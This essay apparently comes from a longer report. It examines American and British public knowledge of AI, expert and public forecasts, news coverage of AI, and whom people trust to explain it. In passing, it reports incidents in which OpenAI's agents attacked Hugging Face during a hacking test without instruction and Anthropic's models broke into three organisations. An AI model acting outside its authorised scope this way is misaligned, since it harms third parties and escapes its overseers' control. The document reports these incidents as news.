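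In a true-or-false test by the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, only 16% of 1,547 adults got the 12 correct answers out of 20 that they needed to pass. About a quarter would have passed by guessing at random. *U.S. Adults Fail AI 101* concludes from the result that most Americans do not understand AI. That may be true, but a pass rate below chance reflects how the test treats people who are unsure as much as it reflects what people know.

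Quiz scores are more useful for comparing groups that took the same test. In the 2024 Rutgers quiz, 29% of people with graduate degrees scored in the high group, compared with 20% of those without a college degree. The knowledge-gap hypothesis predicts that such a difference will grow with news coverage, but the two Rutgers quizzes can't show whether it has grown because they used different statements.

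None of these scores separates knowledge of how AI works from knowledge of what it can do. On the second, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), a University of Wisconsin report from June, found that most people knew AI can make things up, but 41.5% agreed that AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do". The next month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, which investigated, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. OpenAI had set them the test but had not told them to attack Hugging Face. Someone who agreed with the survey statement might still say that humans started it, so the 41.5% probably includes several different beliefs.

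Pew also asked people for the first type of AI that came to mind. Chatbots came first for 29%, robots or science fiction for 8%, and AI agents for less than 0.5%. This suggests that in February 2026 most Americans pictured AI as something that answers questions, while developers were already building it to carry out tasks. People may still have heard of agents without thinking of them first.

All these quizzes are American, so the 45% figure for belief in the database may not hold in Korea or Nigeria. The public-opinion chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) draws on surveys from more than 30 countries, but it has sections on sentiment, jobs, trust and regulation and none on knowledge.

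### How much progress people expect

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks specialists and citizens the same questions about the future of AI. At its launch in 2025, the specialists were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The institute added 60 superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts, and about 1,400 members of the public.

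In the first three waves of the survey, the median citizen predicted less progress than the median expert in 71% of comparisons and more in 21%, with no clear difference in the rest. For example, the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, while the median citizen expected 10%. Self-driving cars made 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips in late 2024. Experts expected that share to reach 20% by the end of 2030, while the public expected 12%.

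This expectation gap is smaller than the gaps among experts. The median expert expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 25% of US sales of newly approved drugs by 2040, while the public's median was 15%. But the most optimistic quarter of experts said 50% or more and the most pessimistic quarter said 10% or less, so the public's median was well within the range of expert opinion. Across the questions, a randomly chosen expert forecast faster progress than a randomly chosen citizen only 16% more often than would happen by chance.

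By the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, the public's views had moved further from those of experts and superforecasters. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked in that wave and nine months earlier how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. The gap between superforecasters and the public doubled, from 0.32 to 0.64.

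Respondents in the same wave forecast when an AI system would complete, with an 80% success rate, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. The groups differed much less about the next few months, with all three forecasting task lengths of 3 to 3.5 hours for the end of 2026.

All of them also seem to have expected progress to slow a lot. Going from 3 hours to 8 takes about 1.4 doublings, which over the period from the end of 2026 to 2037 means the time horizon doubles roughly once every seven years. The experts' medians imply a doubling about every three years, compared with METR's seven months. These medians come from separate questions, so any one person may not have believed both halves, but they are hard to read as a forecast that the trend would continue.

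### How wrong the experts were

One of the panel's forecasts has already proved wrong. In the first waves, 23% of experts and 6% of the public predicted that AI would saturate FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems published by the research institute Epoch AI, by the end of 2030. The panel explained saturation as AI solving on its own a typical problem that could take a doctoral student several days. When Epoch launched the benchmark's hardest tier in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and that Epoch declared this tier saturated.

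The forecast and the result don't match exactly, because the panel asked about FrontierMath as a whole and Epoch's statement was about the top tier. Epoch had also published a corrected version in June, after finding errors in 42% of the problems. No system can get full marks on faulty problems, and an expert who doubted in 2025 that anyone would ever score near 100% may have had such errors in mind. Still, a system that solves almost all of the hardest problems can presumably solve the typical ones. By the panel's description, then, more than three-quarters of the experts and nearly all of the public were wrong.

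AI may also reach the eight-hour mark years before the experts' median date. According to METR, the preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could do tasks of at least 16 hours half the time and tasks of about three hours 80% of the time, a ratio of at least five to one. At that ratio, the working-week horizon that Faisal reported in November would correspond to an 80% horizon of at most eight hours, though this is a rough calculation from one model. Citizens were further out than experts on both questions, which is some reason to say that they lagged, but the experts' forecast was a poor standard to measure them by.

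The panel's members of the public are also mostly people who had been especially engaged in earlier research, and the institute reweights them to match the national population. Weighting can correct for age or education, but not for differences in thinking between keen survey-takers and people who never answer surveys. The summary of wave 8 also defines artificial general intelligence in two ways. In the main text, it is a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. In a footnote, it is a system that exceeds the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

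A blogger who writes as titotal found a more serious fault in one of the early questions. The institute had reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but it had asked what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that "rapid" best described progress. The two figures can differ because some panellists might choose "rapid" after slow progress or reject it after fast progress. In titotal's worked example, an expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance ought to answer about 35%. The question and its scenarios ran to three and a half pages, and at least one superforecaster admitted to misreading it. Another critic complained that even the "slow" scenario was optimistic, since it included household robots that make coffee, and that this might have pushed up people's answers.

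The institute corrected its wording. One of its researchers replied that each of the report's main findings rested on several pieces of evidence, which is fair. The finding that citizens expect less progress than experts comes from dozens of comparisons, most of them about something as concrete as the share of taxi rides.

### Experts and the public on the benefits of AI

Experts expect more from AI than the public does, and they expect it to be better for people. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, which compared the two groups in 2024, found that most adults thought AI would eliminate jobs over the next two decades, while experts were more divided. Some people repeat the results carelessly. A daily.dev summary of Stanford's AI Index, for instance, compares the 56% of experts who expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States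 over 20 years with the 10% of Americans who were more excited than concerned about AI. These figures measure different things, since a person can expect a good result overall and still be more concerned than excited.

Gottfried and colleagues provide a closer match. In February 2026 they asked the public about AI's impact on society over the next 20 years, and 16% expected it to be positive, 40 points below the experts' 56%. Wave 8 of the panel, only two months later, suggests a much smaller gap, with 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public expecting a positive impact.

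Experts gave nearly the same answer in the two surveys, but citizens gave very different ones. The answer options may explain part of that difference. Pew let people say "equally positive and negative", which 31% did, and another 13% were not sure. But even among the 56% who took a side, only 29% were positive (16% of all respondents), still well below 42%. The panel's unusually engaged citizens probably account for some of the remaining gap. Pew's sample is a better guide to the whole population because Pew recruits at random, although only about 3% of the people it tries to recruit end up answering a given survey.

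On the panel's narrower questions, 58.3% of experts thought that AI would make people better at difficult decisions, against 36.9% of the public. Superforecasters, whom the panel chose for their record in geopolitical forecasting, were the most optimistic group, at 69.8%. Financial interest in AI therefore can't fully explain the experts' optimism. About two-thirds of both experts and the public thought that AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

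### How worried people are

In May 2023, six months after the launch of ChatGPT, 61% of Americans believed that AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). Because of the word "could", someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand can agree with this statement, and so can someone who expects disaster within ten years.

Questions about worry are also hard to compare. The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports a June Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73% of respondents were worried about the increased use of AI, up from 68% in an earlier poll. Weeks later, half of the respondents to the Rutgers survey described themselves as worried about AI. Worry is unlikely to have fallen that much in between. The Reuters/Ipsos question mentions increased use, which brings jobs to mind,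 and people may say they worry about something when a pollster asks but not count worry among their feelings about it. Politicians can therefore find a poll to support a claim that three-quarters of voters are frightened of AI, or that only half are.

Neither question measures how many people fear that AI will escape human control. CBS News and YouGov came closer when they interviewed 2,051 adults between 16 and 18 September. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. Very few wanted to stop AI altogether, and most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China.

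Worry has little to do with how much people use AI. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily users were worried, compared with 50% of all respondents. Pew found that adults under 30 were more likely than older people to expect AI to harm society, although younger Americans use it the most. Gallup (2026) reports that attitudes to AI cooled in 2026, most of all among young adults, after improving for two years.

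### Whether the summer of 2026 changed minds

Between February and the autumn of 2026, Americans had new reasons to think that AI was moving too fast. At the end of July, after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. OpenAI paused part of its training in August. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he agreed.

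In February, Pew asked whether AI was advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace, and 63% said too quickly. As the November midterm elections approached, a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Opinion therefore appeared not to have changed between the two polls.

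Pew offered "not sure" as an answer, and 16% of respondents chose it. In the AP-NORC poll, by contrast, the three answers add up to 99%, so almost everyone gave an opinion.

| | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| AP-NORC in the Los Angeles Times, before the midterms | 64% | 27% | 8% | – |

If we leave out Pew's undecided respondents, 75% of the rest said AI was moving too quickly, so the later poll would mean a fall of about ten points. If all of the undecided would have chosen another answer when pressed, the figure stayed the same. YouGov (2026) found 71% in a poll of 9 to 11 May, before the summer's events. Different pollsters can easily get results this far apart from the same public, so the polls don't show that people had become calmer. There is also no sign that the incidents made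 more people say AI was moving too fast.

One reason may be that most people already thought so. Someone who said "too quickly" in February could hold that view more strongly after the summer's news and still give the same answer. In the Rutgers survey, the share of people who were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in the summer of 2026, a change that a question about pace would not show. Some of the increase in concern also came before the incidents. Quinnipiac found in March that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good, up from 44% in April 2025. In the same poll, 51% said AI was advancing faster than they had expected.

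### Democrats and Republicans

In late May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly. In the later AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said so. The partisan gap seems to have grown from 5 points to around 25, almost entirely because fewer Republicans held this view.

If the change is real, it fits what Kahan's theory of cultural cognition predicts when an issue becomes partisan. President Trump had been arguing against slowing down, saying that China would gain an advantage, and his supporters may have followed him. Rutgers found a similar shift in confidence in AI to act in the public interest. Between late 2024 and the summer of 2026, it fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. The overall level stayed at about 46%, so the national total did not show the shift.

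CBS News, however, concluded in September that views on AI "don't closely follow age or partisanship", and that expectations about jobs mattered more. In the Rutgers survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted the government to regulate AI strictly. Supporters of the two parties may have begun to feel differently about AI and those in charge of it before they disagreed about what to do. To test Kahan's theory properly, a pollster would have to compare the gap between the parties among people who did well on an AI quiz with the gap among those who did badly.

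### Whether citizens need to know how AI works

It is reasonable to question whether this knowledge matters, because citizens in a democracy don't have to understand next-word prediction to decide who should bear a risk and who should benefit. Patients are likewise entitled to refuse an anaesthetic, even though few of them can explain how it works.

The Rutgers survey gives this objection some support. Fewer than one in ten people would let AI make the final decision, without human supervision, on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. More would let it assist, with 34% accepting its help with hiring and 26% with parole. About three-quarters wanted employers to tell workers when AI evaluates them. Respondents averaged 48% on the quiz, but they drew sensible distinctions, and a lesson on neural networks seems unlikely to change them.

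The objection is weaker when the right choice depends on what AI can do. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. A voter who believes that AI can only do what humans tell it to may think it is already under control and no new law is needed. Similarly, most people in the CBS poll wanted to slow AI down and also to develop it faster than China. They may be able to have both, but that depends on how far ahead American companies are and whether China would agree to slow down too, which people can't work out from their values.

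To make such decisions, voters mostly need to know what AI systems can do and who controls them. Poll questions about how a chatbot picks its words don't measure this knowledge. Someone who wrongly believes that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database, but knows that AI agents sometimes break into other companies' computers, would be better prepared to judge a bill on AI security than someone who understands how chatbots pick their words but doesn't know about the break-ins.

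Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could imagine self-driving trucks running on his interstate around the clock. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said. He can decide for himself what he would lose and whether that would be fair, but he has to rely on somebody's forecast to judge whether the trucks will arrive in three years or in fifteen, when he will probably have retired.

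## Studies of who explains AI and whom people trust

Theusch will probably get his forecast from the news, a video, a chatbot or somebody he knows. News about AI is plentiful. Simon (2026), in *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, found that about 10% of all stories in more than 1,600 English-language outlets between January 2025 and June 2026 covered AI, compared with about 2% for climate change. If people still know little about how AI works, the reason can't be a lack of stories. It may be what the stories contain and whom they quote.

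### Whom reporters quote

Researchers use content analysis to study who explains AI. They collect articles through a keyword search, write a codebook that defines each category, read the articles, and record details such as where each quoted person works. Several people usually code some of the same articles to check whether they agree.

The best-known study, Brennen and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), analysed eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives (Reuters Institute, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*). People from industry made up 33% of the sources (Reuters Institute, *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*), and academics about 17% (Reuters Institute, *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*).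 The 33% is a share of unique sources, so if a chief executive quoted in several articles was counted only once, the companies' share of all quotations may well have been higher.

This can happen without any bias on the reporter's part, because a product launch comes with a date, a press release and somebody to phone, while a gradual change in how hospitals use software has none of these.

Later studies give a more mixed picture. In *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker examined Swiss, German, British and American news from November 2020 to November 2022. They found that business people and scientists both spoke often, journalists supplied much of the context, and ethics was rarely discussed. When they repeated the analysis with software that picks out names, it overestimated how much politicians took part, because an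 article can name a minister without quoting her. Studies that only count names should therefore be read with some caution.

*Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) reports the highest figure for industry. Of the people quoted in the New York Times from January to March 2024, 67% worked in commercial technology. Only 3.5% of the people mentioned came from civil society organisations. The newspaper also called company staff "AI experts" but described a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert".

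This is twice the British figure from 2018, but it doesn't show that the companies' share has doubled. Barakat studied one American newspaper for three months and doesn't say how many articles she examined. Her sample included a report on a lawsuit by the social network X, and any such report will quote or mention people from the company. She works for The Maybe, a firm that studies the politics of technology and is critical of the industry's power.

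The results also depend on which kinds of statement researchers count. García-Orosa, González-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in the public debate*, collected 2,705 texts from six Spanish newspapers in the year after ChatGPT's launch and identified 878 statements about specific risks. The most prominent speakers were journalists and media outlets, government officials and regulators, and business representatives. Officials may feature more here because the study counted only statements about risk. Regulators are more likely to appear in coverage of what might go wrong than in coverage of product launches, where companies have plenty to say.

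Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, had three graduate students code 208 articles from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal. The coverage was cautious overall, but it was more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were its developers or vendors, which left readers with no other account to compare with theirs. This could be because sources influence the story, or because editors assign short, positive pieces about new products and reporters don't contact critics for them.

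The articles that Vicsek and colleagues studied appeared between July 2021 and June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Such delays are common in this research, and direct counts of who speaks in the news of 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. In *Framing Generative AI*, Lee and Park (2026) studied quoted sources in two elite American newspapers and found that coverage of generative AI most often focused on societal and economic effects. It is unclear whether company voices still dominate as they did in Britain in 2018.

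### From promotion to caution

The tone of coverage is better documented, and it varies by country and subject. In *Covering AI in Danish business*, Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg (2026) coded 498 Danish articles from 2025 about AI in companies. Based on headlines and subheadings, 47% were positive, 32% neutral and 21% negative. Trade magazines were more positive than national news media. The largest category, a third of the articles, covered companies' strategy and positioning.

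Stories about companies that made little or no use of AI were rare. Vestergaard and colleagues cite Eurostat figures showing that fewer than half of Danish companies (42%) used AI in 2025, but a Danish reader could easily conclude from the news that almost all of them did. The three researchers, all trained as journalists, recommend that reporters test companies' promises in practice and speak to more types of source, but they did not record whom the articles quoted.

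The journalism professor Marisa Porto says in Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening* that reporters rarely return to a product later to see whether it worked as described. This is her judgment rather than a count. If she is right, readers seldom learn how a source's earlier claims turned out, so they can't use its track record, which Goldman thought was the most useful evidence for a novice.

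*The Many Morals of AI* (2026) found that North American news about AI stresses cautionary values more than news from other regions does. But North American news is also more negative about other subjects, and much of the difference disappeared once the researchers took this into account. The alarming tone of American stories about AI therefore partly reflects how American journalists write about the news in general.

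Many newspapers have become less promotional about AI than British ones were in 2018. Researchers at Manchester and Groningen compared coverage in the New York Times, the Dutch De Volkskrant and the Brazilian Folha de S.Paulo between June 2020 and September 2023. They found less simple enthusiasm than they had expected, and a recurring idea that they call "open-ended technological inevitability", according to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*. *Artificial Intelligence in 2024*, a thematic study of American legacy media, also describes a move beyond early optimism, with fears about disinformation, jobs, bias, the environment and existential risk. A story can criticize AI and still present its arrival as inevitable. Readers of such stories learn to worry about AI without learning that particular companies decide what to release.

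### Which risks the news covers

In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) measured which AI dangers news outlets report. They gathered articles published from January 2022 to October 2024 in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. A language model found 12,385 articles that described harm from AI, summarised each harm and sorted it into one of seven categories. The researchers sorted 300 harms by hand to check the model, and its agreement with them scored 0.90, where 1 is perfect.

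Of the American articles, 37.3% covered social, economic or environmental harm, such as inequality, and 31.1% covered deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks and disinformation. Failures and dangers of the AI systems themselves appeared in 20%. An article could fall into several categories. Across all six countries, the least common subject was how people interact with AI, including relying on it too much. That category appeared in 9.3% of articles.

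The 20% also overstates how often Americans read that AI might escape human control, because the category includes ordinary faults, such as a chatbot whose safeguards are easy to bypass. Left-leaning outlets wrote mostly about these faults, while right-leaning outlets concentrated on catastrophe and human extinction.

The outlets also differed in what they meant by misuse, though they mentioned it at similar rates (in 43.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 36.2% from left-leaning ones). Right-leaning outlets often meant that the government might use AI to push a leftist agenda, while left-leaning outlets often meant that extremists might use it to spread conspiracy theories. Well-informed Democrats and Republicans could therefore disagree about AI just because they have read about different dangers.

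These figures leave out most subscription newspapers. Allaham and colleagues could download only 17.5% of the articles on their list, partly because of paywalls, and newspapers with paying readers may be the ones that can afford a specialist AI reporter. In the Spanish study, however, risks to civilisation and humanity were one of the two most covered categories. That study counted statements rather than articles, and the single year it covered included the first wave of open letters about extinction.

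### Where people can find an explanation

*AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined how often items about language models in health explain how the models work. The researchers collected 21,773 English-language items published between December 2022 and December 2024 (TikTok's data stopped in August 2024). They used a language model to record whether each item explained that these systems generate text from probabilities rather than retrieve stored information. An article may be accurate and useful without this explanation, for example if it is about job losses.

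| Channel | Items | Median length in words | Share explaining how the models generate text |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 2,254 | 898 | under 3% |
| Research press releases | 634 | 742 | under 3% |
| YouTube | 3,559 | 3,228 | 31% |
| TikTok | 3,272 | 228 | 0.2% |
| Reddit | 12,054 | 297 | 1.1% |

YouTube videos have more room for an explanation, but their length accounts for only part of the difference. A typical video has about 3.6 times as many words as a typical news article. If every 898 words had a 3% chance of containing an explanation, the chance for a whole video would be 1 − 0.97^3.6, or about 10%. The true figure is three times that. Zhou and colleagues point out that YouTube carries many lectures and tutorials, which are meant to teach.

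News covered risks much better. Problems with information quality, such as invented facts, came up in 78.9% of news articles and 76.1% of YouTube videos. So people can learn from the news that chatbots make things up, but almost never why. This fits the American quiz results, in which far more people knew what "hallucination" meant than how a chatbot produces an answer.

Still, at 3% per article, somebody who reads 30 articles has about a 60% chance of meeting at least one explanation, though she may have forgotten it by the time a pollster calls. The software that coded the items also missed some explanations in a check against 100 items coded by hand, but correcting for this would raise the news figure only to about 4%. The subject of the articles is a bigger limitation, because an article about detecting tumours has less reason to describe next-word prediction than one about chatbots in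 general. Other AI news may therefore include explanations more often.

### Confidence in companies, government and parties

The public does not trust the people who speak most often about AI to handle it. In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues found that about six in ten Americans lacked confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively, up from 62% in 2024.

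Confidence in the government seems to depend partly on who is in power. Between 2024 and 2026, when the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share of Republicans without confidence in the government fell from 70% to 61%, while the share of Democrats without confidence rose by 20 points to 74%. Democrats are now also more likely than Republicans to doubt the companies (65% versus 53%), whereas there was no meaningful difference between the parties in 2024.

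Neither party benefits much from this distrust. In the AP-NORC poll before the midterm elections, about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI and nearly two in ten trusted both equally, the Los Angeles Times reports. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better on the issue. The poll also found that 67% of Americans disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI.

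None of these questions measures whom people believe. Someone who thinks OpenAI is reckless may still believe the company when it announces that its new model can break into computers, and may even find the announcement more credible because it is unflattering. To measure belief, a pollster would have to name several kinds of speaker, such as a university scientist, a journalist, a company executive and a friend, and ask how far people trust each of them to tell the truth about AI. Few surveys do this, but a recent British one comes close.

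### Trust in chatbots

For *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), Enock and Margetts surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025. Each person rated six sources of information on two topics chosen at random from health, law, elections, climate change, public services and personal relationships. The sources were chatbots, an expert in the subject, friends and family, online search, newspapers and television, and social media.

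On every topic except relationships, 63% to 71% of respondents trusted chatbots at least somewhat. Experts and online search ranked higher than chatbots on all six topics, and friends and family ranked higher on all but climate change. Newspapers, television and social media ranked lower on all six.

Britain and the United States may not be far apart, because much of the gap between these figures and the American finding comes from the answer options. The American figure, only 21%, counts people who trust AI's information most or almost all of the time. The British figures combine "somewhat" with "very much", and only 16% to 24% trusted chatbots very much on the same five topics.

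The British sample also included unusually many chatbot users. Participants had signed up to a website for online studies, and 93% of them had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in an Ipsos survey for the BBC that Enock and Margetts cite. This affects the results because people who used chatbots every week had 3.3 to 4.5 times the odds of trusting them that other people had, depending on the topic.

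We can estimate roughly how much difference this makes. About 68% of the sample used chatbots weekly, and 66.9% trusted them on health. If weekly users' odds of trusting chatbots were four times those of other people, about 77% of weekly users and 46% of the rest trusted them. In the BBC survey, only 35% of people were weekly users. Applying the same two rates to that mix gives 0.35 × 77% + 0.65 × 46%, or about 57%. That would still be a majority, but chatbots' lead over newspapers might shrink.

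AI was not one of the six topics, so the survey doesn't show whom people would believe about AI. Trust in other experts may not fully carry over to AI experts. When people imagine a health expert, they probably think of a doctor with no shares in a drug company, whereas an AI expert in the news is quite likely to work for a company that sells AI.

### Chatbots as explainers of AI

People can ask a chatbot how it works at any hour, get an explanation at whatever level of difficulty they choose, and ask repeated follow-up questions. The curse of knowledge is less of a problem than in a lecture, because a reader who doesn't know what "weights" are can say so. In the Pew survey, three in ten Americans said chatbots helped keep them informed, and only 5% said the opposite.

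A chatbot is a convenient explainer of AI but not an independent one, because the company that trains it has a commercial interest in how it describes the company's products, safety record and competitors. That doesn't mean the answers are biased. One could check by asking several companies' chatbots the same questions about each company's failures, but a user with only one chatbot can't. Its answers may also be out of date, because its training data stop at a certain date, and a model that hasn't searched the web may describe last year's systems as the newest.

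When a chatbot searches the web, its answers depend on what other people have written. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, examined 65,000 answers from systems made by OpenAI, Perplexity and Google. The answers contained over 366,000 citations, of which 9% were to news, or about one news citation for every two answers. Most of the news citations went to a small number of outlets. The cited outlets leaned liberal, and few had low credibility.

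Yang found that neither the quality nor the political leaning of the cited news had a significant effect on which answers people preferred. A company that improves its chatbot by following users' preferences therefore has little reason to choose better news sources. Yang's data cover all subjects, but the same presumably applies to questions about AI. If newspapers mostly quote companies, a chatbot that summarises those newspapers will pass on the companies' view, and a person who distrusts newspapers may accept that view because it came from a chatbot.

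Chatbots also can't help people who don't know they have something to ask. Someone who is sure that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database has no reason to ask it about next-word prediction.

### Why independent explainers are scarce

An independent explainer is a person or organization that explains AI to non-specialists and has no commercial stake in the conclusions. Such explainers are hard to find for several reasons, and the evidence for these reasons varies widely in quality.

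Many of the people who know frontier AI at first hand work for the companies that build it, and outsiders need permission to use an unreleased model. The studies of quoted sources all found that industry is prominent, but Zai and colleagues found that scientists were too, so academics do appear in the news. A university post does not guarantee independence, since some professors consult for AI companies or take their research money.

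Confidentiality limits what the public can check. For example, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so METR could not explain that evidence to the public even though it had seen it. Companies have also restricted former staff. Until 2024, OpenAI asked people who left to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped these terms after journalists reported on them.

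Explanations also go out of date, so they take work to keep current. Barakat found a 2024 New York Times article that linked "large language models" and "chatbots" to articles from 2020 and 2021, neither of which gave a clear definition. Academic research has the same problem. The newest article that Vicsek and colleagues analysed was three and a half years old when their study came out. Academics who write only for journals will often be explaining systems that are no longer in use.

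People often add that universities reward papers more than public explanation. This is plausible, because a young researcher who needs a permanent job may get little credit for spending a day with a reporter. But the studies of AI news can't confirm it, because they count the people quoted, not those who declined to speak. The idea also somewhat weakens the confidentiality explanation, since a professor with a permanent post is free to talk and has little to lose.

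Finally, disagreement among experts makes any explainer look partisan to somebody. A lecturer can explain next-word prediction without taking sides, but any answer to whether AI could escape human control, even "nobody knows", will sound partisan to some listeners. Surveys provide strong evidence that experts disagree, but there is much less evidence that this stops them from speaking, and many of those who disagree most strongly often speak publicly.

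### The explainers who do exist

Despite these obstacles, the public can choose from a good deal of independent explanation. Its funding and leanings vary widely.

Video channels are probably the easiest place to start learning how AI works. The mathematician Grant Sanderson, who runs the YouTube channel 3Blue1Brown, explains neural networks with animations and relies largely on his viewers for funding. His introduction to the subject has more than ten million views, which is a huge audience for a mathematics lesson but small compared with the almost one billion people who use general-purpose AI. A view also shows only that somebody started the video, not that they finished it or could answer the question about the database afterwards.

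Books and newsletters mostly argue for a position. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that building superintelligence with present methods would lead to human extinction. *The AI Con* (2025), by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, treats much of what companies say about AI as hype. Both books explain how language models work, and a reader of either would probably do well on a quiz about it. But the two books would leave readers with very different expectations of the technology, and people tend to pick the one whose conclusion already appeals to them.

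Some organisations try to improve the news instead of competing with it. The Science Media Centre, a London charity, collects scientists' comments and sends them to reporters while a story is still fresh. It takes money from companies, universities and public bodies, and limits how much most donors may give. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays for reporters to work in established newsrooms. Some of its money has come from foundations that also fund AI safety research. These foundations don't sell AI, so the reporters meet the definition of an independent explainer, but a critic could object that foundations worried about AI will prefer to train reporters who find the worry reasonable.

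Researchers who resign from AI companies have special credibility because they know the companies from the inside and have given something up by leaving. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 and said he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign its exit agreement, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. But people who resign to speak out are not a random sample of staff, since those who think their employer is doing a good job mostly stay, and audiences rarely hear from those who leave without strong opinions. Former employees' knowledge of the companies also becomes outdated over time.

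There is little good evidence about what audiences learn from any of these sources. View and sales figures measure reach, which is only useful if people understand and remember what they saw.

### Whether company warnings are marketing

Company leaders also warn the public about AI, and many critics think they do so to help their business. García-Orosa and colleagues describe this view in the Spanish debate. In this view, talk of distant, existential dangers may draw attention away from harm that is happening now and help companies avoid rules that would slow their growth. Describing AI as an uncontrollable force also makes its makers seem less responsible for it, as Gebru and Bender argue about "rogue models". One could add that warning about a product's enormous power also advertises it.

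We can compare the first part with news coverage. If the warnings had diverted attention, present harms should have received little coverage. In the American articles that Allaham and colleagues studied, social, economic and environmental harm was the most common subject, well ahead of the dangers of AI systems themselves. The Spanish coverage fits the prediction better, since risks to civilisation were among its leading subjects, but so were risks to individuals. These findings don't rule out attempts at diversion, which could have failed.

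The claim about regulation looks weaker in 2026 than it did in 2023. The Los Angeles Times reports that leaders of frontier AI companies are calling for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. A company that only wanted to avoid regulation would be unlikely to ask for this. Critics can reply that a large company may welcome rules if it can help write them and its smaller rivals can't afford to follow them. That is a serious possibility, and judging it would require seeing which rules the companies support once there is an actual bill.

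Warnings can also harm a company in ways that ordinary advertising does not. Anthropic's disclosure that its models had broken into three organisations could bring lawsuits and frighten customers. OpenAI lost time when it paused part of its training. Neither step proves that the companies' motives are pure, because an incident may come out anyway and a company is often better off reporting it first. But anyone who thinks the warnings are only marketing has to explain why the companies sometimes act on them to their own detriment.

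Marketing can't be the whole explanation for warnings about the dangers of AI, because they don't come only from people with something to sell. Hinton quit his job before he began warning the public, and many academics without shares in an AI company have said similar things. Other academics disagree with them, so this doesn't settle whether the danger is real.

Goldman's calculation helps to separate a speaker's motive from the truth of what he says. If a chief executive is equally likely to warn about his technology whether or not it is dangerous, because the publicity is good for him either way, his warning should not change anyone's mind. It is not evidence that the technology is safe, either. A researcher with no such interest might give the same warning with a probability of 60% if the danger were real and 20% if it were not. Her warning should then triple a listener's odds that the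 danger is real.

The companies that warn about AI also advertise it, sometimes in the same week, and listeners can't tell from the wording alone whether a statement is meant to warn or to advertise. It helps more to know whether anyone outside the company has been able to check it. When OpenAI calls a new model a "generational leap", other people can test the model once it is on sale. But if a company says an unreleased model is too dangerous to sell, the public has to rely on the outsiders the company has given access to, and on what it lets them publish.

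## Interviews and briefings that show what policymakers know

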